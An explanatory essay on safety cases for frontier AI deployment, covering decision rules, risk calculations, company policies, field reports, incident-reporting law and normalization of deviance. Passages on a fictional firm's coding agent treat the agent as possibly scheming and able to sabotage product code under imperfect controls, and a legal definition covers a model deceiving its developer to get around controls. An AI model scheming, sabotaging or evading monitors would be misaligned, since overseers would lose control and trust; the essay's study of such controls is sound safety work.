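Under a narrower rule, only certain findings rule out deployment. Littlewood and Wright report that in the British nuclear industry, failures in testing would be unacceptable regardless of what the statistics showed. In the earlier example of a system that failed once and handled 6,635 other demands correctly, the statistics still gave 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. A nuclear regulator following this rule would reject it anyway. Littlewood and Wright don't explain why, but one good reason is that the statistics assume the engineers understand the system and their tests,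 and an unexpected failure suggests that they may not.

If people define a veto in advance, it also stops them from arguing away an inconvenient result. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues similarly ask DeepMind to explain in its safety case what observed behaviour would make the case invalid. In the invented example, a sensible veto might be "the model completes the task without human help, and an independent assessor confirms it". The firm's message would not trigger this yet. A veto triggered by unconfirmed reports would be a mistake, because with 20 firms testing the model, at least one false report could be more likely than not.

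The main danger of a veto is that it gives developers a reason not to test thoroughly. If one success by the model can stop a release, the safest commercial strategy is to test with mediocre tools, which are less likely to produce that success. Vetoes therefore work best when someone other than the developer does some of the testing.

A more flexible rule allows release once people have assessed and accepted the remaining risk, on the grounds that every real system has some doubts that nobody can remove. While the firm's report is unverified, both this rule and the strictest one block release, because a model that can complete the task is too dangerous for anyone to accept the doubt as minor. The two rules differ if the investigation fails, for example because the firm has lost half its logs and nobody will ever know what happened. The strictest rule would then block release indefinitely,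 whereas the flexible rule would let the developer argue that the risk is small for other reasons, such as better safeguards. The flexible rule's weakness is that the decision depends on who estimates the risk and who accepts it.

Under the fourth rule, the developer assumes the danger is present until it can rule that out. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues apply this rule to a different danger in a worked example about RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent to write its robots' software. It assumes the agent is misaligned and relies on controls that should prevent harm anyway.

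In the invented example, the developer would assume the model could complete the task, and release it only if the safeguards were good enough on their own. It could take this approach on the day the firm's message arrived, without waiting for the logs. The approach is attractive because it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. But the safety argument then depends entirely on the safeguards, which may be no easier to verify. The safeguards can also block legitimate users, because requests from people defending a network often look much like requests from people attacking it.

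The last rule is to limit or stage the release while work continues. The developer could give the model to a few customers whose identities it has checked, or leave out the tools that the firm used. RobotCorp's plan does this on a small scale by requiring the agent to pass its tests again whenever the model, its software or its permissions change. Until it passes, the agent may suggest changes to the code but cannot add them to the product. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend gradual deployment more generally for systems that nobody has enough experience with, because each step can increase understanding.

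But a quiet trial among vetted customers is weak evidence about attackers, because vetting is supposed to keep attackers out. Some steps are also hard to reverse. RobotCorp could suspend its agent within minutes, but code it had already written would still be inside robots on factory floors. RobotCorp would audit every affected product and recall it if necessary, which is much slower than suspending the agent. Similarly, if someone misuses the model in the invented example, the developer can close the account but can't take back what the attacker has learned.

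### Three statements about open defeaters

Three publications seem to conflict on how much an open defeater matters. Robin Bloomfield co-wrote all three, and Stephen Barrett co-wrote two.

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that people must either defeat each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt shown to pose negligible risk. In April 2026, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues wrote in their review of DeepMind's case that if a safety case has unmitigated defeaters, "the residual risks cannot be accepted". In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published a table of defeaters for RobotCorp, many of them open, and wrote that their presence "should not be treated as evidence that the case will fail".

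The first two statements conflict only if read literally. Bloomfield and Rushby define a residual doubt as a defeater that people have been unable, or have chosen not, to eliminate or fully mitigate, so there could hardly be any residual doubts if no unmitigated defeater were ever acceptable. But the April review also says that doubts may remain if someone has assessed the risk, communicated it and accepted it. The reviewers were objecting that DeepMind had listed its own defeaters and predicted that its case would hold in the near future, but had not estimated the risks or explained why they were acceptable. On that reading, the two statements are consistent, and a developer can't turn an open defeater into a residual doubt just by mentioning it.

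RobotCorp first asked whether to deploy the coding agent, but its safety team found that it could not make the case for deployment. The August statement is instead about whether the company should pay for more work on controls and evidence before deciding whether to deploy. An open defeater is a good reason not to deploy a system, and it can also be a good reason to fund more research. RobotCorp does not claim that the agent is safe to deploy now, and much of the evidence in its case is still marked "to be gathered".

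The table lists 18 defeaters. RobotCorp has replaced the claim that one of them applied to, and the other 17 are unresolved. The authors rate six as high-severity, but three of these apply only to the argument that the agent is unable to scheme, which they plan to drop. Here are some of the entries.

| Defeater | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The AI may act faster than oversight can respond | Unresolved | High |
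| The properties that make code oversight work may share a way of failing | Open | High |
| Using the agent may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways | Open | High, and more evidence or better arguments cannot solve it |
| Nobody has derived the numerical safety target or assessed confidence in it | Open | Moderate |
| Staff may use the agent where company rules forbid it, without anyone noticing | Open | Moderate |

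The third entry will be a problem when RobotCorp reconsiders deployment. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, a doubt this serious can't be residual, so RobotCorp would have to change the system or how people use it. The reassuring sentence from August would not help, because it is about what more work might achieve.

The fourth entry also matters more than its rating suggests. RobotCorp's target is a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that three months of using the agent will lead to unacceptable harm, which includes any death or a loss of more than $10 million. The authors assign a quarter of this risk, 1 in 40,000, to scheming by the agent. But the claim about sabotaged product code already uses the whole 1 in 40,000, which leaves nothing for harm that a scheming agent could cause through the company's other systems. The authors say they have not yet set these allocations, so this is unfinished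 work more than a mistake, but some of the allowed risk still has to be assigned to that other harm.

Changing the decision was reasonable, and the authors expect real companies to do the same, but it doesn't remove the need for a justification. They admit that nobody compared the cost of developing the controls with the productivity RobotCorp hoped to gain, so the case for funding the work is incomplete too. A company could also approve a series of small, harmless-looking steps until so much money depends on deployment that refusing it is no longer realistic.

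The developer in the invented example can use the same distinction. The firm's report is a very good reason to pay for better tests, but no reason to abandon the model. Whether to release the model now is a separate decision.

### The chain of confidence

The previous section gave a formula for overall risk when an argument may be wrong. In symbols,

R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok).

P(ok) is the probability that the safety argument holds, R(ok) is the risk if it does, and R(not ok) is the risk if it does not. People estimate how wrong they might be and then apply the same reasoning to that estimate, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the "chain of confidence".

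For the invented example, let R be the chance that someone uses the model in a serious attack during its first year. Suppose this is 0.0001 if at least one leg of the safety case holds and 0.05 if both fail, and that the developer has promised not to release a model with a risk above 0.002. The combined doubt after the firm's unverified report was 2.5% if the legs are independent and 10% if they overlap fully. With a doubt of 2.5%,

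R = 0.975 × 0.0001 + 0.025 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0013,

which is within the limit. With a doubt of 10%,

R = 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0051,

which is more than twice the limit. The executives could therefore approve or refuse the release on the same evidence, depending on an assumption about independence that may appear only as a side-claim deep in the safety case.

They can make this assumption easier to examine by working backwards from the limit, which allows a combined doubt of at most about 3.8%. There is a 25% chance that the model can do the task, so the safeguards must have at most about a 15% chance of failing if it can. That chance is 10% if the legs are independent and 40% if they overlap fully. Repeating the firm's attempt with the safeguards on would test this directly.

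The next table compares a full release with one limited to vetted customers. It assumes that this limit would change only the risk when both legs fail, reducing it from 0.05 to 0.01.

| What the investigation finds | Relation between the legs | Combined doubt | Risk of full release | Risk of limited release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm was mistaken | Independent | 0.3% | 0.00025 | 0.00013 |
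| The firm was mistaken | Fully overlapping | 3.2% | 0.0017 | 0.0004 |
| Nothing yet | Independent | 2.5% | 0.0013 | 0.0003 |
| Nothing yet | Fully overlapping | 10% | 0.0051 | 0.0011 |
| The firm was right | Independent | 10% | 0.0051 | 0.0011 |
| The firm was right | Fully overlapping | 40% | 0.020 | 0.0041 |

A full release meets the limit of 0.002 if the firm was mistaken and misses it if the firm was right, whether or not the legs are independent. Independence therefore determines whether a full release meets the limit only while the report is unverified, which is a strong reason to check the report before doing more elaborate calculations. A limited release meets the limit in every row except the last, so it looks like a reasonable choice while the report is being checked.

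The fourth rule is to assume that the danger is present, which puts the developer in the last two rows from the start. A full release would then be unacceptable until the developer had strengthened its safeguards enough to cut their chance of failure to about 3.8%. The rule is stricter than it sounds, because dropping a doubtful argument doesn't strengthen the remaining one.

The weakest number in these calculations is probably the 0.05. It describes what would happen if the developer's understanding were wrong, which is exactly the situation the developer knows least about. Suppose the assessor is only 80% confident in it and thinks the risk could otherwise be 0.5. Applying the formula again gives

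R(not ok) = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14.

Even with independent legs and a doubt of 2.5%, the overall risk is now about 0.0036, well above the limit.

In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues start from the view that people can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true. The most cautious response is to assume that harm is certain whenever the argument is wrong, so that R(not ok) is 1. The developer would then need about 99.8% confidence in its argument to meet the limit. Hardly any argument about a frontier model deserves that much confidence, so a developer that wants to release anything has to defend a lower value for R(not ok). Fast detection, limits on access and the ability to withdraw the model all help, because they reduce the harm without requiring more confidence in the argument.

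### Two company decisions

Companies have already had to make such decisions. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than it had used for any earlier model. Its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025), concerns a threshold in the company's safety policy for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

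Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had this ability, but for the first time it could not clearly rule it out. It therefore applied the protections as a precaution and said they were provisional. In one trial described in the model's system card, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. That was close enough to the threshold to cause concern, but it didn't settle whether the model had crossed it. The protections included classifiers that check conversations for dangerous content in real time, and tighter security to prevent theft of the model's weights. Anthropic did rule out the next level of danger, so its uncertainty was limited to one threshold.

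OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI defines "High" biological capability as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company had no definitive evidence that the system could do this, but chose to treat it as High anyway and switched on the safeguards for that level. These included one monitor that detects conversations about biology and a second that judges whether the content is dangerous.

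Both companies followed the fourth rule, and neither had to delay its product until the dispute over the dangerous ability was settled. This suggests that the rule is practical, at least when the safeguards are ready and affect few legitimate users. Anthropic expected its new measures to block only a narrow set of topics. A rule that required a company to restrict half of all programming questions would be much harder to follow. Under the fourth rule, the most important claim is that the safeguards are good enough, and the companies' decisions don't show that.

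The rule would be harder to apply to some other dangers, such as a tendency to deceive people or to exceed instructions. If a model might know too much about weapons, a developer can block conversations about weapons. But these tendencies could appear in almost any task, so there is no obvious set of topics to block.

The companies made both decisions themselves. The decisions are good evidence that a developer can act on incomplete evidence, but we can't tell from them how often developers face similar evidence and release the model without extra safeguards, because a company has little reason to publicise that.

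### Company rules on inconclusive evidence

Anthropic's decision followed from a written rule. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that applied in May 2025 required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. In the invented example, this rule would require stronger safeguards as soon as the firm's message cast serious doubt on leg one. The developer could relax them if the report turned out to be false.

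Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 with a version that relies more on regular risk reports, in which the company assesses the overall level of risk. An overall assessment can include more evidence than a single threshold. But it leaves more to judgement, and outsiders will find it harder to say in advance what the company should do if a result is inconclusive.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives more discretion to an internal Safety Advisory Group. After reviewing the tests, the group can conclude that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can recommend deeper research if it needs more evidence. Letting the group leave the question open is sensible, but the framework doesn't require OpenAI to assume in the meantime that the model has crossed the threshold, so the company's precaution with ChatGPT agent was voluntary.

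Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the level of ability it considers dangerous. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues describe the rule in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of testing will stay below the dangerous level too. The gap between the two levels is a sensible margin for error when tests are slightly too weak, but it works less well if they are weak in a way nobody has noticed. In the invented example, the developer's 60 clean runs would have looked reassuring about its next model as well, and the firm's better tools would have undermined the conclusions about both models.

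The reviewers add that DeepMind's safety case relies on its models lacking certain abilities, some of which DeepMind is working to improve, since situational awareness makes a product more useful. A rule that lets a past clean result keep counting is riskier when the developer is deliberately moving towards the threshold.

These rules mostly concern a developer's own tests. The harder case in the invented example is a single unverified report from outside. A good rule would specify how quickly the developer must investigate such a report, what restrictions apply until then, and who decides when the matter is closed.

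### Wrongly releasing and wrongly withholding

Most work on safety cases concentrates on the mistake of accepting a false claim. Littlewood and Wright mention the opposite mistake, rejecting a true claim, and say it may have important economic consequences, but they leave it out of their analysis. A developer has to consider it, because if it wrongly rejects the claim that a model is safe, every week of delay deprives people of a useful model, including people who would use it to find and fix security flaws.

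Suppose a serious attack would cause $10 billion in damage, and delaying the release to check the firm's report would cost $30 million. With the earlier risks of 0.0013 and 0.0051, the expected damage from releasing immediately is $13 million if the legs are independent and $51 million if they overlap fully. In the first case, the delay costs more than it could save. In the second, it is worthwhile if the check removes more than about three-fifths of the risk.

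These figures are invented, and they leave out things that money measures badly. The example also considers only immediate release and waiting, when a limited release could provide some of the benefits at a fraction of the risk. But it shows why a fixed limit on risk and a comparison of costs can give different answers. When the legs are independent, both the limit of 0.002 and the comparison of costs permit an immediate release. If the investigation cost only $5 million, the limit would still permit an immediate release, but the comparison would favor investigating first. A limit protects people from a developer that overstates the benefits of release, but it shouldn't discourage anyone from making a cheap check.

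Wrongly withholding a model is also easier to correct than wrongly releasing one. A developer can release a withheld model later, but withdrawing a released model, where that is possible, does not undo the harm it has done. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues consider an extreme version of this when they apply their method to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for an international treaty to halt the development of superintelligent AI. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, continuing leads to human extinction, while if they are wrong, stopping means giving up medical, scientific and economic benefits and falling behind any country that does not stop. Countries could join or leave a treaty later, but they could not reverse an extinction.

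Irreversibility is a good reason to give extra weight to the case for waiting, but it doesn't settle every decision. Delay can also do permanent harm, for example to patients who die before a treatment arrives. A competitor with weaker safeguards may also release a similar model first, so that withholding the safer one protects fewer people. Developers have an interest in believing this last argument, so they should have to support it with evidence about what the competitor is likely to do.

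### Who may accept a risk to others

The calculation with a $30 million delay weighs all costs equally, whoever pays them. In practice, the developer bears much of the cost of waiting, while the victims of an attack bear most of the damage. If the developer expects to pay only a tenth of the $10 billion, its own expected loss from releasing immediately is between $1.3 million and $5.1 million. An honest developer that counts only its own costs would then find the investigation a bad investment, even if the legs overlap fully.

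RobotCorp has the same problem. Its head of product development decides whether to deploy the agent, and the stated purpose of using the agent is to speed up product development. A sabotaged robot might injure workers at other companies, who take no part in the decision.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the tolerability of risk as a social and political question that includes who bears the risks and who benefits. Engineers can't answer it from the system alone. People tolerate deaths from cars more readily than deaths from trains or aircraft. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, people have also judged the risk of being killed by a self-driving car 100 times less tolerable than that of an accident caused by a human driver. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety opened such questions to public discussion, and the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, publishes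 how it decides which risks are tolerable.

DeepMind has similarly written that society, not the company, should decide which harms from AI count as severe. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues replied that until society reaches a consensus, DeepMind must at least make clear what scale of harm its safety case covers. That seems right, because although a company may be the wrong body to choose the threshold, leaving it undefined is still a choice, and one that nobody else can check.

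A risk limit that seems low for one company can also allow a high total risk across many companies. If 1,000 companies each met RobotCorp's target of 1 in 10,000, and their risks were independent, there would be almost a one in ten chance that at least one caused unacceptable harm during three months of use. If they all used the same model, a single flaw could affect many of them at once. Somebody has to assess the total risk, because it can be high even when every company stays within its own limit.

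Whoever accepts a risk should understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that decision-makers write a personal statement of what they understand about a case and what they do not. For each gap, they record whether the decision depends on it. If it doesn't, the gap is harmless. Otherwise, they must fill the gap, justify relying on someone else who understands the matter, or refuse to decide. The researchers also suggest tests, such as changing one fact in the case and asking the decision-maker to predict the consequences.

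In the invented example, the executives might not need to know how the firm's tools work. They should be able to say what would happen to the safety case if the firm were right, and why a release can look acceptable if the argument's legs are independent but unacceptable if they aren't. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues designed tests of this kind of understanding but haven't yet tried them on decision-makers, so nobody knows how well they work. A perfect score would show that the executives understood the risk, but not that they were entitled to accept it for other people.

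Dividing the decision would be better. A public body, or at least someone who gains nothing from the release, could set the limit on risk before the results come in. The developer would then have to show that it meets the limit, and an independent assessor with access to the firm's logs could judge whether it has shown this. The executives would still decide whether the model is worth releasing, but they could no longer raise the limit when a report like the firm's arrives.

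## Responding to field reports after deployment

Suppose the developer in the invented example chooses the limited release and gives the model to vetted customers while it checks the security firm's report. Customers will use the model in ways no tester tried, and some will send field reports, which are information from outside the planned evaluations about how a system behaves in real use. Three weeks after the release, one customer writes that the model completed the dangerous task with the safeguards on.

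*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists when and how to update a safety case after deployment as an open research question. The methods for handling defeaters suggest a six-step procedure.

1. Log the message on the day it arrives, with the model version, the sender's tools and anything the sender left out.
2. Check whether the sender really had access to the model, and what they would gain from a false report.
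3. Link the report to every claim it would affect if it were true.
4. Give those claims an interim status, and apply any restriction planned for that situation.
5. Try to reproduce the result with the sender's own tools and settings.
6. Restrict the model's use, repair it, narrow the claim or withdraw the claim.

The interim status comes before the attempt to reproduce the result because reproducing it may take weeks, and customers keep using the model in the meantime.

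The details of a field report matter more than who sent it, because neither a good reputation nor anonymity settles whether the report is correct. A developer that runs the model on its own servers may already have a record of the customer's session and, if so, can read what the model did instead of trying to reproduce it.

The customer's message affects both legs. If it is true, the safeguards failed and the model completed a task it should be unable to complete if leg one is correct. The firm's earlier message affected leg two only indirectly, because the firm had not said whether the safeguards were on.

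Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, an open defeater leaves the top claim unsupported. A developer can delay a release until the defeater is resolved, but after release it is running a system without a complete safety case. But a popular service receives many complaints, and if each became a defeater, the top claim would never be supported again. It makes sense to log every message, but to attach a defeater only if the message has enough detail to check and would change the release decision if true.

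| Response | When it fits | What the developer then has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict use | The danger depends on a tool, setting or group of users that the developer can exclude | People cannot get around the restriction |
| Repair the system | The developer knows the cause | The repaired version no longer does what the sender reported, and has no new faults |
| Narrow the claim | The system is still safe for most uses | Real use stays within the narrower claim |
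| Withdraw the claim | The report is right and no repair is available | Another argument supports the top claim; otherwise the release has to end |

Restricting use is usually the quickest response, so it should normally come first. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes restrictions for driverless cars, from lowering their speed to keeping them out of certain areas or grounding the whole fleet. How fast the company has to act depends on the size of the fleet and how much the risk has risen.

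Repairs need their own argument because they can fail at several points. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a template for changing an autonomous system over time, which covers these points with separate claims that the agreed changes are adequate, that engineers implement and deploy them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is sound.

### Reports that nobody can reproduce

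A failed attempt to reproduce a result is only a negative test and has the same weaknesses as the developer's 60 clean runs. It does not refute the customer's message, so the defeater stays open and the restriction stays in place.

The developer should record how many attempts it made and the lowest success rate they could have detected. It should also check that it repeated what the customer did, with the same model, instructions and safeguards. Any of these may have changed since, so the developer needs to keep the old versions. It can also ask the customer to try again while its engineers watch.

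If attempts to reproduce the reported behavior fail, the original record is the best evidence left. A complete log of the model doing the task refutes leg one even if the model never does it again. If there is no log, the developer has to decide what to do while still uncertain, for example by assuming that the danger is present. It should set a date for this decision in advance, because people easily start to treat an unreproduced report as if it had been refuted.

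Old reports can also become more important later. Suppose two customers each send a message that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Neither message is strong evidence alone, but if the customers found the problem independently, the two messages together are nine times as likely if the danger is real, which makes them almost as strong as the firm's message. If the second customer was just repeating the first, the second message adds almost nothing.

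### Indicators and triggers

A developer that waits for a report before deciding how to react will have to decide under pressure. Makers of driverless cars can avoid some of that pressure with safety performance indicators, which the safety standard UL 4600 requires. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false and the safety case needs an update. How smoothly a car takes corners is therefore an indicator only if a safety claim depends on it.

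One bad event does not always violate an indicator. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident of a particular type per 100 million km. If incidents occur at exactly that rate, a fleet that has driven 50 million km has a 39% chance of at least one, so a single incident is unremarkable. The chance of three or more is 1.4%, so three incidents would be a good reason to doubt the claim.

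A claim that a model can't do something has no such budget, because one confirmed success disproves it. A budget would make more sense for a claim that the safeguards stop nearly all attempts.

Ratiu and colleagues distinguish lagging indicators, which count events such as crashes, from leading indicators, which count warning signs such as a fail-safe that activates unexpectedly. Under UL 4600, a company may not rely on lagging indicators alone. In the invented example, a leading indicator could be the number of attempts that the first safeguard misses and the second stops.

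Indicators can show that a claim is false but not that it is true because, as Ratiu and colleagues point out, a claim can fail while all its indicators look fine. They also point out that a large safety case has too many claims to monitor every one.

### A trigger for the invented example

Before the limited release, the developer could commit to acting on even one credible customer report that the model completed the dangerous task with the safeguards on. Within 24 hours of such a report, the developer would switch off the tools that customer used, for everyone. An assessor who gains nothing from the release would then examine the logs. The restriction would end only if the assessor found that the report was false, or if the developer repaired the safeguards and a red team with the customer's log still couldn't get past them.

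The threshold of one report follows from the earlier numbers. The developer promised to keep the risk below 0.002. In a limited release, the risk is 0.01 if both legs fail and 0.0001 otherwise, so to keep that promise the combined doubt can be at most about 19%. Suppose a credible report is ten times as likely if both legs have failed as if they have not, the same ratio the assessor used for the firm's message. The table compares this report with a weaker one that is three times as likely.

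| Relation between the legs | Combined doubt before | After a credible report | Risk | After a weaker report | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.5% | 20% | 0.0021 | 7% | 0.0008 |
| Fully overlapping | 10% | 53% | 0.0053 | 25% | 0.0026 |

One credible report is enough to exceed the limit in both rows, though barely when the legs are independent. A weaker report exceeds it only when the legs overlap heavily.

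The developer also has to define "credible" strictly. If it has 500 customers and each has a 1% chance of sending a false report, it should expect about five false reports. A report with no supporting record would then be much weaker evidence than assumed in the table. The trigger should therefore require a session log or another record that the developer can check.

### Monitoring for dangers that nobody has foreseen

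A trigger covers only events that somebody thought to count, yet developers also propose monitoring for dangers nobody has thought of. Barrett, Fox and colleagues met this problem in their hypothetical developer's plan to detect new kinds of cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. The monitoring addresses one doubt but introduces another that is just as hard to assess, because nobody can say how much harm a missed attack would do.

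Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to quantify doubts like these by asking 50 copies of a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to estimate how likely each doubt was to be correct. The copies could revise their answers over up to five rounds. The estimates were 71% for the doubt that cyber risks may outpace monitoring, 69% for the doubt that serious attacks may stay undisclosed, and 67% for the doubt that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down.

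The estimates changed little when the researchers repeated the exercise, but copies of one model have the same training and can all be wrong in the same way. The doubts are more useful than the percentages because a developer can act on them. For instance, it could give victims a confidential way to report attacks, and give the power to order a shutdown to someone whose pay does not depend on sales.

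Another problem with the seven-day timetable is that the developer would revise the safety case before taking the model offline. The model could therefore stay in use for six days after the developer learned of the attack. It would be safer to restrict the model first and revise the safety case afterwards.

Ratiu and colleagues suggest also monitoring the indicators themselves to find gaps in monitoring. If a serious loss occurs without a warning from any indicator lower in the safety case, the company knows its indicators are inadequate. In the invented example, the developer should check whether its own monitors detected anything during the customer's session. If they did not, it has found a gap in its monitoring as well as in its safeguards.

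Responding to field reports works only after something has gone wrong. Ratiu and colleagues raise the possibility that no set of indicators is good enough for a complex system in a changing environment. A developer that relies on monitoring to catch unforeseen dangers should therefore also limit how much harm a missed danger could do, for example by keeping the number of customers small.

### Waymo's freeway ban

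Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had a strong safety record when conflicting field reports arrived. According to the company's own analyses, its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

In November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get around a California Highway Patrol traffic break. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles decided that Waymo's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November.

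Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). That is true, but the crash record could not settle the matter, because it does not include cars that drive through a work zone without crashing. Waymo had also allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), so an average over all its driving could hide a problem with freeways.

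Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn that automated vehicles may reduce risk overall while shifting some of it onto other people. In this case, road workers could be in more danger even if everyone else is safer.

The DMV's main reason was that the problem kept coming back. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) describes a June recall to fix the cars' software after they drove into highway construction zones in at least 13 cases. Those cases were evidence of a flaw in the cars. The November incidents were also evidence that the repair had not worked, which is a reason to trust Waymo's next repair less without independent checks.

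Limiting the ban to freeways let the DMV respond to the incidents there without ignoring the good record elsewhere. Waymo's cars can still carry passengers on city streets, and the ban lasts until the company shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the order covered only California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. This was sensible, because a software flaw that appears near San Francisco may well affect cars in Phoenix too.

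But a limit on scope only prevents dangers that are confined to the excluded area. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo later recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Police direct traffic on city streets too, so a freeway ban does not solve the problem with hand signals.

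Waymo can keep its cars off freeways because it controls where they drive. An AI developer would find a similar limit harder to enforce, because people who want to misuse a model will look for ways around it. The developer therefore needs restrictions that work against determined users, such as removing a tool altogether.

### Incident-reporting law

Waymo needs a permit from the DMV to operate, so the DMV could act on incidents in which nobody was hurt. Laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to report incidents, and the American ones define an incident narrowly.

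California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Mayer Brown, 2025). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) sets the same 24-hour deadline for imminent danger, but otherwise allows only 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition prevents a developer from putting off the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished.

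Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice from 2025 have two to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the type of harm.

New York's definition of a critical safety incident, in the bill text published by the New York State Senate, covers four situations:

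- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California's definition is essentially the same. The customer's message in the invented example fits none of these situations, because nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive its developer. Neither state would require the developer to report it, although a warning is most useful before anyone gets hurt.

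Neither New York's nor California's law expressly requires a developer to redo its safety analysis after an incident. In New York, a developer that learns more after its first report may file an amended one, but does not have to. New York also requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it at least once a year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. McGuireWoods (2025) describes similar rules in California. These duties concern a company's general procedures, whereas a safety case is about a particular system.

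New York's law could still indirectly require a developer to revise its safety case. A large developer's framework must describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation if the company does not follow its framework. A developer that promises in its framework to re-examine its safety case after a serious field report would therefore have to do so. But the law does not require this promise, and a vague framework is easier to comply with.

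The EU's code goes further, committing its signatories to update their report on a model if they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined their justification for accepting its risks. The customer's message, if credible, would probably meet that condition, because it gives reason to doubt both parts of the developer's argument.

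## How organisations come to discount anomalies

A trigger for reopening a safety case only helps if the people who see a warning treat it as one. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how engineers and managers at NASA came to accept repeated warnings about a seal in the space shuttle's booster rockets. She called this process "normalization of deviance". On 28 January 1986 the seal failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

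Organisations begin to discount anomalies when engineers notice something the design does not allow for, analyse it, and judge the risk tolerable, often after a repair. They go ahead, and nothing bad happens. When the next anomaly appears, they compare it with the last one they accepted instead of with the original design, so a slightly worse anomaly seems tolerable too.

Suppose the developer in the invented example expects its first safeguard to stop every attempt at the dangerous task. In the first month of the limited release, the safeguard misses two attempts, and a second safeguard stops both. The team adjusts a filter and concludes that two misses a month are tolerable. The first safeguard then misses three attempts the next month, then four, then six. Each figure is only one or two higher than the last one the team accepted, but six is three times the first figure, and the original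 standard was zero. The second safeguard was meant as a backup, but the developer now depends on it every week.

In Vaughan's account of the normalisation of deviance, as Astronomy summarises it, NASA staff followed every prescribed procedure while the risk that the procedures allowed them to accept kept growing, so an auditor would have found no violations. Someone who skips a required test and signs the form, by contrast, knows that they have broken a rule. People often use the term more loosely, for any bad habit that spreads because nothing has gone wrong yet. Geraghty, in *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)*, includes skipped checklists and silenced alarms.

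### The Challenger record

Each of the shuttle's boosters came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings at all, but after the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They worked on the problem for years. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* says that they used heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant, and that NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttles kept returning.

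The second ring in each pair made this easier to believe. In December 1982 NASA formally stopped counting it as a reliable backup, but many engineers and managers kept treating it as one. In April 1985 gas burned through a primary ring in a nozzle joint and damaged the ring behind it. NASA then imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone resolves a problem, but waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

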